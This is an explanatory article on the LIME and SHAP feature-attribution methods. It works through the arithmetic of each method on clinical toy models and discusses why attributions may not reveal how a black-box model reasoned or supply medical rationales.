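# LIME and SHAP feature attributions compared with explanations of how a black-box model reasons

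## What can it mean to explain a black-box decision?

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. They give each input a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. Doctors have a particular interest in such explanations because they are usually still responsible for the result when they act on a model's output. But doctors often want to know how the model reasoned, or want reasons they could defend to a colleague, and it is not obvious that a list of numbers provides either.

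In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Grote (2023) imagines that a model flags a patient in intensive care as at high risk of kidney failure. If the doctor on duty asks why, there are at least four different answers, and having one does not guarantee having the others.

### Four answers to one question

The doctor may want to know which entries in the record moved the score. Each entry is a feature, meaning one input to the model, such as the patient's age or the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly. In Grote's toy example, LIME attributes 25% of the prediction to advanced age, 20% to high blood pressure, 15% to high creatinine, and smaller shares to other features. The number for each feature is its contribution, and the whole list is a feature attribution. The percentages simplify a little, because real contributions can be negative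 when a feature lowers the score. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), calculates contributions by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour on altered copies of the case. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), calculates them by taking the gap between this patient's score and the average score and dividing it among the features.

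Or the doctor may want to know what change in the inputs would have prevented the alert. "With a creatinine of 1.4 instead of 2.1, and everything else the same, the score would have stayed below the threshold" is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. The ideal counterfactual changes the inputs as little as possible. It can help someone understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, and Wachter and colleagues point out that none of these aims requires an account of the algorithm's internal logic. They also stress that a counterfactual describes only what the output depends on, which need not match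 how the world works. Lowering the creatinine figure in the kidney patient's record, for example, would stop the alert but would not improve the patient's kidneys.

In a third sense, explaining a decision means describing the model's decision procedure, the steps it took. If the hospital had used a printed checklist, the doctor could read the steps from it: creatinine is up by half since yesterday and urine output is low, so raise the alarm. A neural network's steps are arithmetic operations, far too many for anyone to follow. The network that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained on chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* had 6,963,081 parameters, the numbers that training sets. A usable account would have to describe the procedure much more coarsely, in terms of which findings the network combines and where its thresholds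 lie, and still be true of the arithmetic. Grote's percentages don't show, for example, whether age and creatinine each added to the score separately or whether high creatinine counts only in patients over seventy.

Finally, the doctor may want to know why the conclusion is medically sound. A rationale gives reasons that a clinician can check against the patient and medical knowledge, for example, that a day of low blood pressure has deprived the kidneys of blood and urine output has been falling since. These reasons are about the patient, whereas contributions, counterfactuals and decision procedures are about the model. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish why a system refused someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. They add that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping the two questions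 apart.

Clinicians can easily mistake an explanation of a model's output for an explanation of a patient's condition. *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from CHAI, a British research hub on healthcare AI, describes a patient whom a model flags for sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading contribution. That contribution shows only that the model's output depended on blood pressure. A clinician would naturally infer that sepsis made the pressure drop and that the patient needs urgent treatment, which may well be true, but the contribution doesn't establish it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of these methods, explains that most of them compute associations relative to a chosen set of reference cases. The results become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that the data satisfy even more rarely.

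A rationale matters to the patient as well as the doctor. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, considers a model that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her that the model has a good record, but that doesn't explain why it ranked this operation above a smaller one. Others hold that thorough validation is enough, as it is for drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. Holm grants that it may be enough in some cases, but argues that doctor and patient need a rationale when they must deliberate together.

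*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) argues that the explanation people need depends on their role. Engineers need to know the variables inside the system because they must change its behaviour. People who use its output to make decisions, such as doctors, mostly need to relate that output to things in the world. For them, transparency means "looking out" at the environment more than looking inside the machine. On this view, a doctor doesn't need to understand the network's arithmetic, provided that the regularity the model has learned corresponds to a real one among patients.

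### The vocabulary, applied to the same patient

A black-box model is a predictive model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that this can happen because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. The kidney model would be a black box if it were a network with millions of parameters or a ten-line formula that the vendor refused to disclose.

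A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, without changing the model. Running SHAP on the trained kidney model is an example. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough to follow directly, such as a points score that the doctor adds up by hand.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why this patient set off the alert tonight. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, for instance that creatinine usually matters most when it scores intensive-care patients. Ribeiro and colleagues note that globally important features may be unimportant in a particular case, and vice versa.

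The most important distinction is between faithful and plausible explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. "The alert came from the creatinine level" is faithful if creatinine drove the kidney model's output. It is plausible if it convinces a kidney specialist, which it might do even if creatinine didn't drive the output.

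Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented case to show that an explanation can help users without reflecting how the model works. In this case, a system explains a model's output by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors. Better results with an explanation therefore do not establish that it is faithful. Neither does expert approval, because people who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that these tests rest on different assumptions, that their results can vary across tasks and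 models, and that measuring faithfulness therefore remains an open problem.

### A procedure that is no reason

Research on chest X-rays has repeatedly shown that models do not always reach their conclusions in medically sensible ways. An accurate account of how a model made a decision therefore may not justify that decision medically.

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. Because of this gap, ranking the pooled images from these two sites by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick case scores above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The team also trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from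 both. One thing it had learned to detect was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right.

That network was trained to identify the hospital, so it does not prove that a pneumonia model uses the token. The evidence about pneumonia comes from a separate experiment, in which the team built some training sets with equal rates of the disease at the two hospitals and others with rates that differed up to 99-fold. With equal rates, the pneumonia network scored 0.739 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.732 on images from the third system, in Indiana. With the most extreme imbalance towards Mount Sinai, recognising where an image was taken raised the network's score to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals, but its score on the Indiana images fell to 0.641.

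A hospital's rate of pneumonia is real information, but the doctor already knows which hospital this is, and the rate has no bearing on what the film shows about this patient's lungs.

Other groups have found similar behaviour. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school of the University of Washington, reported that models for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays gave weight to side markers and image corners as well as, or instead of, the lungs. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise five chest conditions and then blacked out parts of the test images. For all five, the networks did better on images without the lungs than on images showing only the lungs. An enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs can remain visible outside the mask, which can explain part of this result. That explanation is less convincing for pneumonia, where networks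 trained and tested on images with a whole rectangle around the lungs removed still reached an AUC of at least 0.74. Networks do not always rely on such shortcuts. In the same test on photographs of the eye, removing the optic disc, which clinicians examine for glaucoma, reduced performance to roughly chance.

A procedure can also be a poor reason for a prediction even when it is closely related to the disease. Many American hospitals have used a sepsis alert from the records company Epic. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens suspects that some of the data behind the alert encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. Clinicians order blood cultures and antibiotics once they think a patient may have it. If the score rises because a doctor ordered a culture, a perfectly faithful explanation would present the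 doctor's suspicion as evidence that the suspicion is correct.

### A good reason that the model did not use

A sound justification for a prediction can also fail to describe how the model made it. Advanced age, high blood pressure and raised creatinine are all good reasons to worry about a patient's kidneys, and a doctor could write a sound note citing them even if the model had in fact responded to the ward the patient was in.

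Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, think that if an explanation gives good reasons for a decision, it matters less than critics suppose whether those reasons match how the decision was reached. Human experts, they observe, often explain their judgements in ways that do not match how they arrived at them, and people rely on those explanations anyway. In their example, a manager turns down a proposal for lack of budget, which is a good justification even though the actual motive is fear for the manager's own position.

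But they also concede that the manager in the example would still say no if the money turned up. The doctor in intensive care would face the same problem. Suppose treatment brings the creatinine down but the alert stays on. If creatinine was driving the score, something else must now be keeping it high, and the doctor should look for it. If the model never used creatinine, the doctor can't draw that conclusion from the alert. A sound rationale that is unconnected to the model can support tonight's decision without helping the doctor interpret the model's next output. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is possibly the worst case, at least when someone with power over another person mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning. Their example is a judge looking at a prediction of reoffending.

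### The doctor in the LIME paper

The ambiguity goes back to the paper in which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME. In its opening illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME picks out sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it, and a doctor uses this short list to decide whether to trust the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues write that people usually have prior knowledge of the subject, which they can use to accept or reject a prediction if they understand "the reasoning behind it".

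The doctor sees three symptoms with weights. To turn these into reasoning, the doctor has to add that the symptoms go together in flu and that the model combined them for that reason. Holm describes a version of this problem with heat maps, which colour the parts of a scan that mattered most to a model. The map does not show why the bright area mattered, so the clinician supplies a reason, most likely whatever a clinician would have looked for there. The more sensible the highlighted features are, the less the reader notices doing this.

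Ribeiro and colleagues also support their view with a dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to predict the diagnosis. Nobody would spot this from the predictions alone, but a doctor would see it at once in an explanation with "patient ID" at the top. The list of contributions is enough for the doctor to learn that the model relies on the ID number and that there is no rationale for the prediction. The doctor can conclude much less from a list with sneezing and headache at the top. The central question about using LIME and SHAP in the clinic is how far contributions can substitute for an account of the model's steps or for medical reasons.

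## How do LIME and SHAP compute a feature's contribution?

LIME and SHAP both run the model many times on altered versions of one patient's record. Each version keeps some of the patient's features and removes others. Both methods use the resulting changes in the model's output to calculate one number per feature, but they do this calculation differently.

In an invented example, a hospital model estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating based on two findings, low blood pressure and raised lactate (an acid that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen).

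| Low blood pressure | Raised lactate | Model's risk |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.10 |
| yes | no | 0.30 |
| no | yes | 0.20 |
| yes | yes | 0.80 |

The patient has both findings. Low blood pressure alone adds 0.20 to the starting risk of 0.10, and raised lactate alone adds 0.10. With only these two effects, the patient's risk would be 0.40. It is 0.80, so the combination adds another 0.40. Any method that reports one number per finding has to include this joint effect somewhere.

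### How LIME builds its surrogate model

LIME first describes the case in terms a person can read, which may differ from the model's own inputs. A text classifier may represent each word as a long list of numbers, but Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text by which words it contains, and an image by its patches of similar neighbouring pixels. For each altered copy of the case, LIME marks a word or patch 1 if it is kept and 0 if it is removed, so the original case is a row of ones. LIME removes a patch by greying it out.

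The meaning of "absent" is less obvious in a table of measurements, since every patient has some blood pressure. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the standard software divides each feature's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the training cases. A feature counts as present in a copy if its value falls in the same bin as the patient's, and as absent otherwise. The explanation is therefore about a range of values, such as "lactate above 2.4", rather than lactate in general.

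LIME then generates the altered copies. For texts and images, it randomly picks how many parts to keep and which ones. For tables, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from that bin, making 5,000 copies by default. Because it draws each feature separately, the copies ignore any correlation between features. The black box then scores each copy. Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took them about ten minutes.

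Copies that resemble the patient should count for more, because LIME tries to describe the model's behaviour near this case only. If $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the case $x$ and a copy $z$, the weight of the copy is

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. In the version for tables, the squared distance is the number of features that have moved to another bin, so each additional changed feature multiplies the weight by the same factor.

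Finally, LIME looks for a simple surrogate model $g$ that imitates the black box $f$ on these weighted copies:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the surrogate fits. For each copy, LIME squares the difference between the black box's output and the surrogate's, multiplies it by the copy's weight, and adds up the results. The penalty $\Omega$ measures how complicated the surrogate is. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear surrogates and set the penalty to zero if at most $K$ features have a non-zero coefficient and to infinity otherwise, which limits the explanation to $K$ features.

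Finding the best set of $K$ features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select features with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. They then fit the coefficients of the selected features by weighted least squares. If this selection step is skipped, LIME's software for tabular data uses ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients towards zero. Garreau and von Luxburg show that at the default settings the shrinkage is too small to notice.

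Ribeiro and colleagues describe two situations in which this procedure cannot work well. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they have a sepia tint, no list of present and absent patches can express that. If the model's output is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no linear surrogate will fit it well. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the copies and showing the user the result.

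### LIME's numbers for the patient

Two findings allow only four copies, so the example needs no random sampling. Suppose the weight halves with each finding removed, which keeps the arithmetic easy; in real use, the factor depends on the width. The copy with both findings then has weight 1, the two copies with one finding have weight ½ each, and the copy with neither has weight ¼. The surrogate has an intercept and one coefficient for each finding.

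Because removing one finding halves the weight whether or not the other is present, each coefficient in the best fit is just the difference between two weighted averages. For low blood pressure:

- average output with the finding: (1 × 0.80 + ½ × 0.30) ÷ 1½ = 0.633
- average output without it: (½ × 0.20 + ¼ × 0.10) ÷ ¾ = 0.167
- coefficient: 0.633 − 0.167 = 0.467

For raised lactate:

- average output with the finding: (1 × 0.80 + ½ × 0.20) ÷ 1½ = 0.600
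- average output without it: (½ × 0.30 + ¼ × 0.10) ÷ ¾ = 0.233
- coefficient: 0.600 − 0.233 = 0.367

The fit's weighted average must equal that of the four outputs, which is 1.075 ÷ 2.25 = 0.478. For each finding, the inputs that include it carry two-thirds of the total weight, so the intercept is 0.478 − ⅔ × 0.467 − ⅔ × 0.367 = −0.078.

For the patient with both findings, the surrogate predicts −0.078 + 0.467 + 0.367 = 0.756, whereas the model's output is 0.80. For a patient with neither finding, the surrogate predicts an impossible risk of −0.078. Both errors come from fitting a sum of separate effects to a model whose effects are not additive. With a limit of one feature, LIME would drop lactate, keep 0.467 for blood pressure, and predict only 0.63.

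In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, in a slightly simplified version of LIME, the surrogate's output generally differs from the model's at the case being explained, even when the model is linear.

### How SHAP divides the same prediction

SHAP uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If the employees arrive one at a time, an employee's share is the amount the profit rises when that employee walks in, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. SHAP treats the features as the employees and the model's output as the profit.

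The patient's two findings can arrive in two orders. The reference is a patient with neither finding, so the output starts at 0.10.

- Blood pressure first: the output rises from 0.10 to 0.30, then lactate takes it from 0.30 to 0.80. Blood pressure gets 0.20 and lactate gets 0.50.
- Lactate first: the output rises from 0.10 to 0.20, then blood pressure takes it from 0.20 to 0.80. Lactate gets 0.10 and blood pressure gets 0.60.

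The average for blood pressure is (0.20 + 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.40, and the average for lactate is (0.50 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.30. Adding both to the starting value gives 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.80, exactly the model's output.

For any number of features, the contribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is each possible group of features without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output given only the features in $S$. The bracket is the change in output when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features, there are two such groups, the empty one and the one containing the other feature, and each has a weight of ½.

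$v(S)$ is hard to compute because most models cannot run on a record with missing features. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given the known features, $E[f(z) \mid z_S]$. When no features are known, this is the base value, the model's average output over the reference data. The example has only one reference patient, so "unknown" means "absent" and the base value is that patient's output, 0.10.

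When only some features are known, SHAP's definition requires averaging the model's output over patients who share those known values, but a dataset may contain few such patients or none. Lundberg and Lee therefore usually fill in the missing features with values from the reference data, without matching patients on the known features. This gives the exact average only if the known and missing features are independent.

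Low blood pressure increases the output by 0.20 when lactate is normal and by 0.60 when lactate is raised. Both methods average these two differences. SHAP weights them equally and gets 0.40. LIME gives the 0.60 twice as much weight, because copies with raised lactate are closer to this patient, and gets 0.467.

Both methods therefore also spread the joint effect of 0.40 over two bars. SHAP adds half of it to each finding's separate effect, so blood pressure gets 0.20 + 0.20 and lactate gets 0.10 + 0.20. LIME adds two-thirds of it, or 0.267, to each finding. These two shares total 0.533, which is more than the joint effect, and the surrogate's intercept compensates by being 0.178 below the model's real starting value. Neither explanation has a separate entry for the combination.

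### The properties behind Shapley values

Averaging over orders is one of many ways to divide the 0.70 difference between the base value and the patient's risk among the features. Lundberg and Lee defend this method by listing three properties that an additive explanation should have.

**Local accuracy** means that the base value and the contributions add up to the model's output for this case. In the example, SHAP's numbers do this but LIME's do not. Garreau and von Luxburg point out a structural reason for the failure in tabular LIME. Two patients whose values fall in the same bins get the same surrogate, apart from sampling noise, so the surrogate cannot match the model's output for both if the model gives them different risks.

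**Missingness** means that a feature absent from the case being explained gets a contribution of zero. This property has no effect when the patient's record is complete.

**Consistency** means that a feature's contribution must not fall between an old model and a new one if the feature raises the new model's output at least as much as it raised the old one's, whatever other features are present. Suppose the hospital retrains its model, and low blood pressure now adds 0.25 on its own and still adds 0.60 alongside raised lactate. A method that gave low blood pressure less than its earlier contribution of 0.40 would break the rule.

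According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, Shapley values are the only additive contributions with all three properties. They derive it from a result that Peyton Young published in 1985, which also requires symmetry, meaning that two features that always have the same effect must get the same contribution. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) had listed symmetry as an assumption, but a year later Lundberg and Lee argued that consistency already implies it.

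Contributions can add up correctly and be consistent yet differ between interchangeable features, as van Batenburg (2025) proved with a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. Suppose a rule always removes the features in one fixed order and gives each the drop it causes. If it removes blood pressure first, the patient's prediction falls from 0.80 to 0.20, and removing lactate then lowers it to 0.10. The contributions are therefore 0.60 for blood pressure and 0.10 for lactate, which add up correctly with the base value. They are also consistent, since each is a single difference of the kind that the consistency rule compares. But if a model outputs 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both, the rule gives 2 to the feature it removes first and 1 to the other, even though the two are interchangeable.

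Van Batenburg proves that Shapley values are the only solution once symmetry is restored to the list of conditions and some definitions are repaired. The thesis also shows that the formula printed in the 2017 paper can violate local accuracy, and corrects it. These faults are in the statement of the theorem and do not affect the averages worked out above.

The theorem also has a more practical limit, because it takes $v(S)$ as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* stresses that the choice of this function remains open. Two analysts who fill in missing features differently can both satisfy every property and still report different contributions for the same patient.

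### Computing the values for a real model

Twenty features form more than a million groups, so software can rarely work through the formula directly. One solution is to sample some of the possible orders and average over those. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses a regression instead. It keeps LIME's linear surrogate and squared loss, drops the complexity penalty, and replaces the proximity weights. For $M$ features, a copy that keeps $|z'|$ of them gets the weight

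$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

These weights are larger for copies that keep few or most of the patient's features than for copies that keep about half, whereas LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the patient. With ten features, a copy that keeps one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a copy that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. The formula gives infinite weight to the copies that keep all or none of the features, which in practice forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at those two points.

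In the example, the intercept must therefore be 0.10 and the two coefficients must add up to 0.70. The remaining copies have one finding each. Their outputs alone would give coefficients of 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to 0.30, or 0.40 too little. Because these copies have equal weight, splitting the shortfall equally gives the smallest total squared error. Each coefficient therefore rises by 0.20, to 0.40 and 0.30, the same as before.

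For more complicated models, the choice of weights has a large effect on the estimates. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee compared LIME's usual weights with the Shapley weights on two decision trees. Some estimated effects changed sign on a tree that used ten features, and the effects changed in size on a tree that used only three of 100 features.

Kernel SHAP usually uses a sample of the possible copies, so its results are estimates. Chen and colleagues tested several such estimators against exact values. On datasets with 10 and 79 features, a version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each sampled group of features with the group of all the others approached the exact values fastest. On a dataset with 280 features, methods that used more of their samples on the features whose effects varied most did better.

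TreeSHAP computes feature contributions without sampling for models built from decision trees. A decision tree sends each case through a series of splits, such as "is blood pressure low?", until the case reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents the algorithm, which passes all the groups of features down the tree at once and tracks what proportion of them reaches each leaf. The algorithm follows the patient's branch at a split on a known feature, but at a split on an unknown feature it follows both branches, weighting each by the share of training cases that took it.

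Suppose the hospital's model is a tree that splits on blood pressure and then on lactate, and 30% of the training patients had low blood pressure. If only the raised lactate is known, the expected output is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.38.

According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the computing time per leaf grows with $M2^M$ for the direct calculation, where $M$ is the number of features, and with $D^2$ for TreeSHAP, where $D$ is the depth of the tree. For 20 features and a depth of six, these terms are about 21 million and 36. Chen and colleagues note that following the branches only approximates the expected output given the known features. Another version of TreeSHAP replaces the removed features with values from a set of reference cases, and its results are exact for that way of removing features.

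### When the model is linear

Contributions are easiest to interpret when the model is itself a weighted sum, $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$. If the features are independent, revealing feature $j$ replaces its average with the patient's actual value. The output then changes by the same amount whatever else is already known, so every order gives the same answer:

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - E[x_j])$$

The contribution is the coefficient times the distance from the mean. Suppose each unit of lactate adds 0.05 to the risk, the average lactate is 2.0 and the patient's is 4.0. The SHAP contribution is 0.05 × (4.0 − 2.0) = 0.10. A patient with exactly average lactate gets a contribution of zero, however much weight the model puts on lactate. (Lundberg and Lee print the base value for this case as the intercept $b$, but the sum works only if it is the model's average output.)

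Chen and colleagues point out that multiplying the coefficient by the raw lactate value, 0.05 × 4.0, implicitly compares the patient with someone whose lactate is zero, and nobody has a lactate of zero.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficient for a linear model is also proportional to $w_j$. The distance, however, is the average of the values that LIME draws in the patient's bin minus the average for the other three bins. If the four bins have averages of 0.8, 1.2, 1.8 and 4.2, a patient in the top bin gets 0.05 × (4.2 − 1.27), or about 0.15. A patient with a lactate of 6.0 is in the same bin and also gets 0.15, whereas the SHAP contribution doubles to 0.20.

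### What one number means

The two methods can thus give different numbers for the same feature without either being wrong. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses both to explain one patient's low predicted risk of heart disease. With SHAP, the type of chest pain lowered the risk most, contributing −0.15. LIME gave chest pain only −0.02 and ranked the absence of angina during exercise first, at −0.13. The SHAP contributions add up to −0.19, the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average. LIME's coefficients do not add up to that difference, so a reader cannot use their total to check that the explanation is complete, as Padmanabhan and colleagues note.

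For the patient with low blood pressure and raised lactate, SHAP starts from the reference output of 0.10 and adds the findings one at a time, in every possible order. The SHAP bar of 0.40 for low blood pressure is the average increase in the model's expected output, across those orders, when that finding is added.

The LIME coefficient of 0.47 comes from a linear model fitted to the black box's outputs on altered copies of this patient's data, with the copies most similar to the original given the most weight. In that linear model, the output is 0.47 higher when low blood pressure is present than when it is absent, with lactate unchanged.

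## Do the contributions show how the model reached its decision?

A SHAP contribution is an average over several comparisons, and averaging discards information. Two models can therefore work in quite different ways and still produce identical contributions for the same patient. A doctor who sees only the contributions cannot tell which model produced them.

### Two rules with the same contributions

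Lundberg and Lee used a model that shows this. It calculates a sickness score from two symptoms, fever and cough, and gives a patient with both a lower score than a patient with only one. The table compares this model with a simpler rule that gives one point per symptom.

| Fever | Cough | Sickness score | One point per symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 5 | 1 |
| no | yes | 5 | 1 |
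| yes | yes | 2 | 2 |

For a patient with both symptoms and a reference patient with neither, adding fever first raises the sickness score by 5, but adding it after cough lowers the score from 5 to 2. Fever's contribution is the average of these changes, (5 − 3) ÷ 2 = 1, and the same calculation gives cough 1. Under the points rule, each symptom adds 1 in either order, so each contribution is again 1. Both models also have a base value of 0 and an output of 2, so their SHAP explanations are identical.

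If the cough went away, however, the sickness score would rise to 5, while the points total would fall to 1. Reading "+1 for cough" as "the cough is making this patient's score higher" is therefore right for the points rule but wrong for the sickness score.

Replacing the 5 with any other number would not change the contributions. If either symptom alone gives a score of $a$, each contribution is $(a + (2 - a)) ÷ 2 = 1$. With two features, SHAP reduces four outputs to three numbers, the base value and two contributions. With 20 features, it reduces the outputs for more than a million groups of features to 21 numbers.

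In a user study, Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit for a sickness score of 2 between the two symptoms. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model, so the study tested whether SHAP divides credit the way people do when they already know the rule. A doctor has to work out the rule from the credit instead, and countless rules would give each symptom a credit of 1.

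LIME does distinguish these two models. With the weights used for the patient with low blood pressure and raised lactate, it gives each symptom a coefficient of −0.33 for the sickness score and +1 for the points rule. If the weights fall off so steeply that the copy with neither symptom hardly counts, the coefficients for the sickness score approach −3, the amount each symptom changes the score of a patient who already has the other. But LIME then cannot distinguish the sickness score from a rule that starts at 8 and subtracts 3 per symptom. Both give 5 for one symptom and 2 for two, although a healthy person scores 0 on the sickness score and 8 under the subtraction rule.

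Even the full table of outputs would not show the steps the model took to produce them. A program could look up the sickness score in the table, or calculate it as 5 × fever + 5 × cough − 8 × fever × cough. Both programs give the same result for every patient, so a method that only runs the model and records its outputs, as LIME and Kernel SHAP do, must explain them in the same way. Such methods could recover at most how the output depends on the inputs, and the contributions preserve only part of that.

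### A deciding feature with a contribution of zero

Contributions can also direct attention to the wrong feature. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) demonstrate this in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* with a small regression tree (a decision tree that outputs numbers) that has two yes/no features. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 regardless of $x_2$. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is 3/2 when $x_2 = 1$ and −1/2 when $x_2 = 0$.

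The case to explain is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$, with an output of 1. Here $x_1$ settles the output on its own, and changing $x_2$ would make no difference. If all four combinations of values are equally common, the expected outputs are:

- with neither feature known: (−1/2 + 3/2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 3/4
- with only $x_1$ known: 1
- with only $x_2$ known: (3/2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5/4
- with both known: 1

The contributions are the averages over the two orders:

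- $x_1$: ½ × (1 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 5/4) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0
- $x_2$: ½ × (5/4 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1/4 + 0 = 0.25

The contributions add up to the difference between the output and the base value, as they should. But they assign all of that difference to the feature that has no effect on the output, and none to the feature that decides it. Suppose $x_1$ stood for septic shock and $x_2$ for age over seventy. For an elderly patient in shock, the chart would attribute the whole difference from the average to age, even though the tree never checks the age of a patient in shock.

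The irrelevant feature's contribution can be arbitrarily large. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) replace the outputs 3/2 and −1/2 with $1 + 2\alpha$ and $1 - 6\alpha$. The deciding feature still gets 0, and the irrelevant one gets $\alpha$, which can be any positive or negative number. Létoffé and colleagues also constructed examples where the problem occurs with continuous features and outputs that vary smoothly.

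The exact zero depends on the even split in the reference data. If $x_2$ were 1 in only 40% of the reference cases, independently of $x_1$, the contributions would be 0.05 for the deciding feature and 0.30 for the other. The deciding feature would still rank below the other, which would mislead anyone who wants to know what settled the output.

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it was meant to explain how the expected output changes as features become known, not to find the features that guarantee the output. Lundberg and Lee describe SHAP values as explaining how to get from the base value to the output, averaged over all orders in which the features can be learned. Learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output by 1/4 if $x_2$ is still unknown and lowers it by 1/4 if $x_2$ is known, so the average change is zero. Létoffé and colleagues use a different standard, under which a feature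 is relevant if it belongs to a set of features that guarantees the output and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. The only such set here contains $x_1$ alone, so $x_1$ is relevant even though its SHAP value is zero.

This reply defends the calculation well, but it rules out a common way of reading the result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues (2021), who wanted to know which entry criteria affected the measured benefit of treatment. Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a criterion made no difference to the hazard ratio, their measure of patient survival. The tree shows that this inference is unsafe, because two effects that cancel out can also produce a value of zero, though their conclusion about the trials may still be correct.

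Marques-Silva and colleagues attribute the problem to the use of expected outputs as the quantity to divide, not to Shapley's rule. They would instead divide the result of a logical test of whether the known features guarantee the prediction. Such a test takes a lot of computation. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

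### Can contributions predict the effect of a small change?

The fever score and the regression tree are tiny models built as illustrations, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same difficulty arises for a large class of models and for every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness is their name for local accuracy, which means that the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the base value. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

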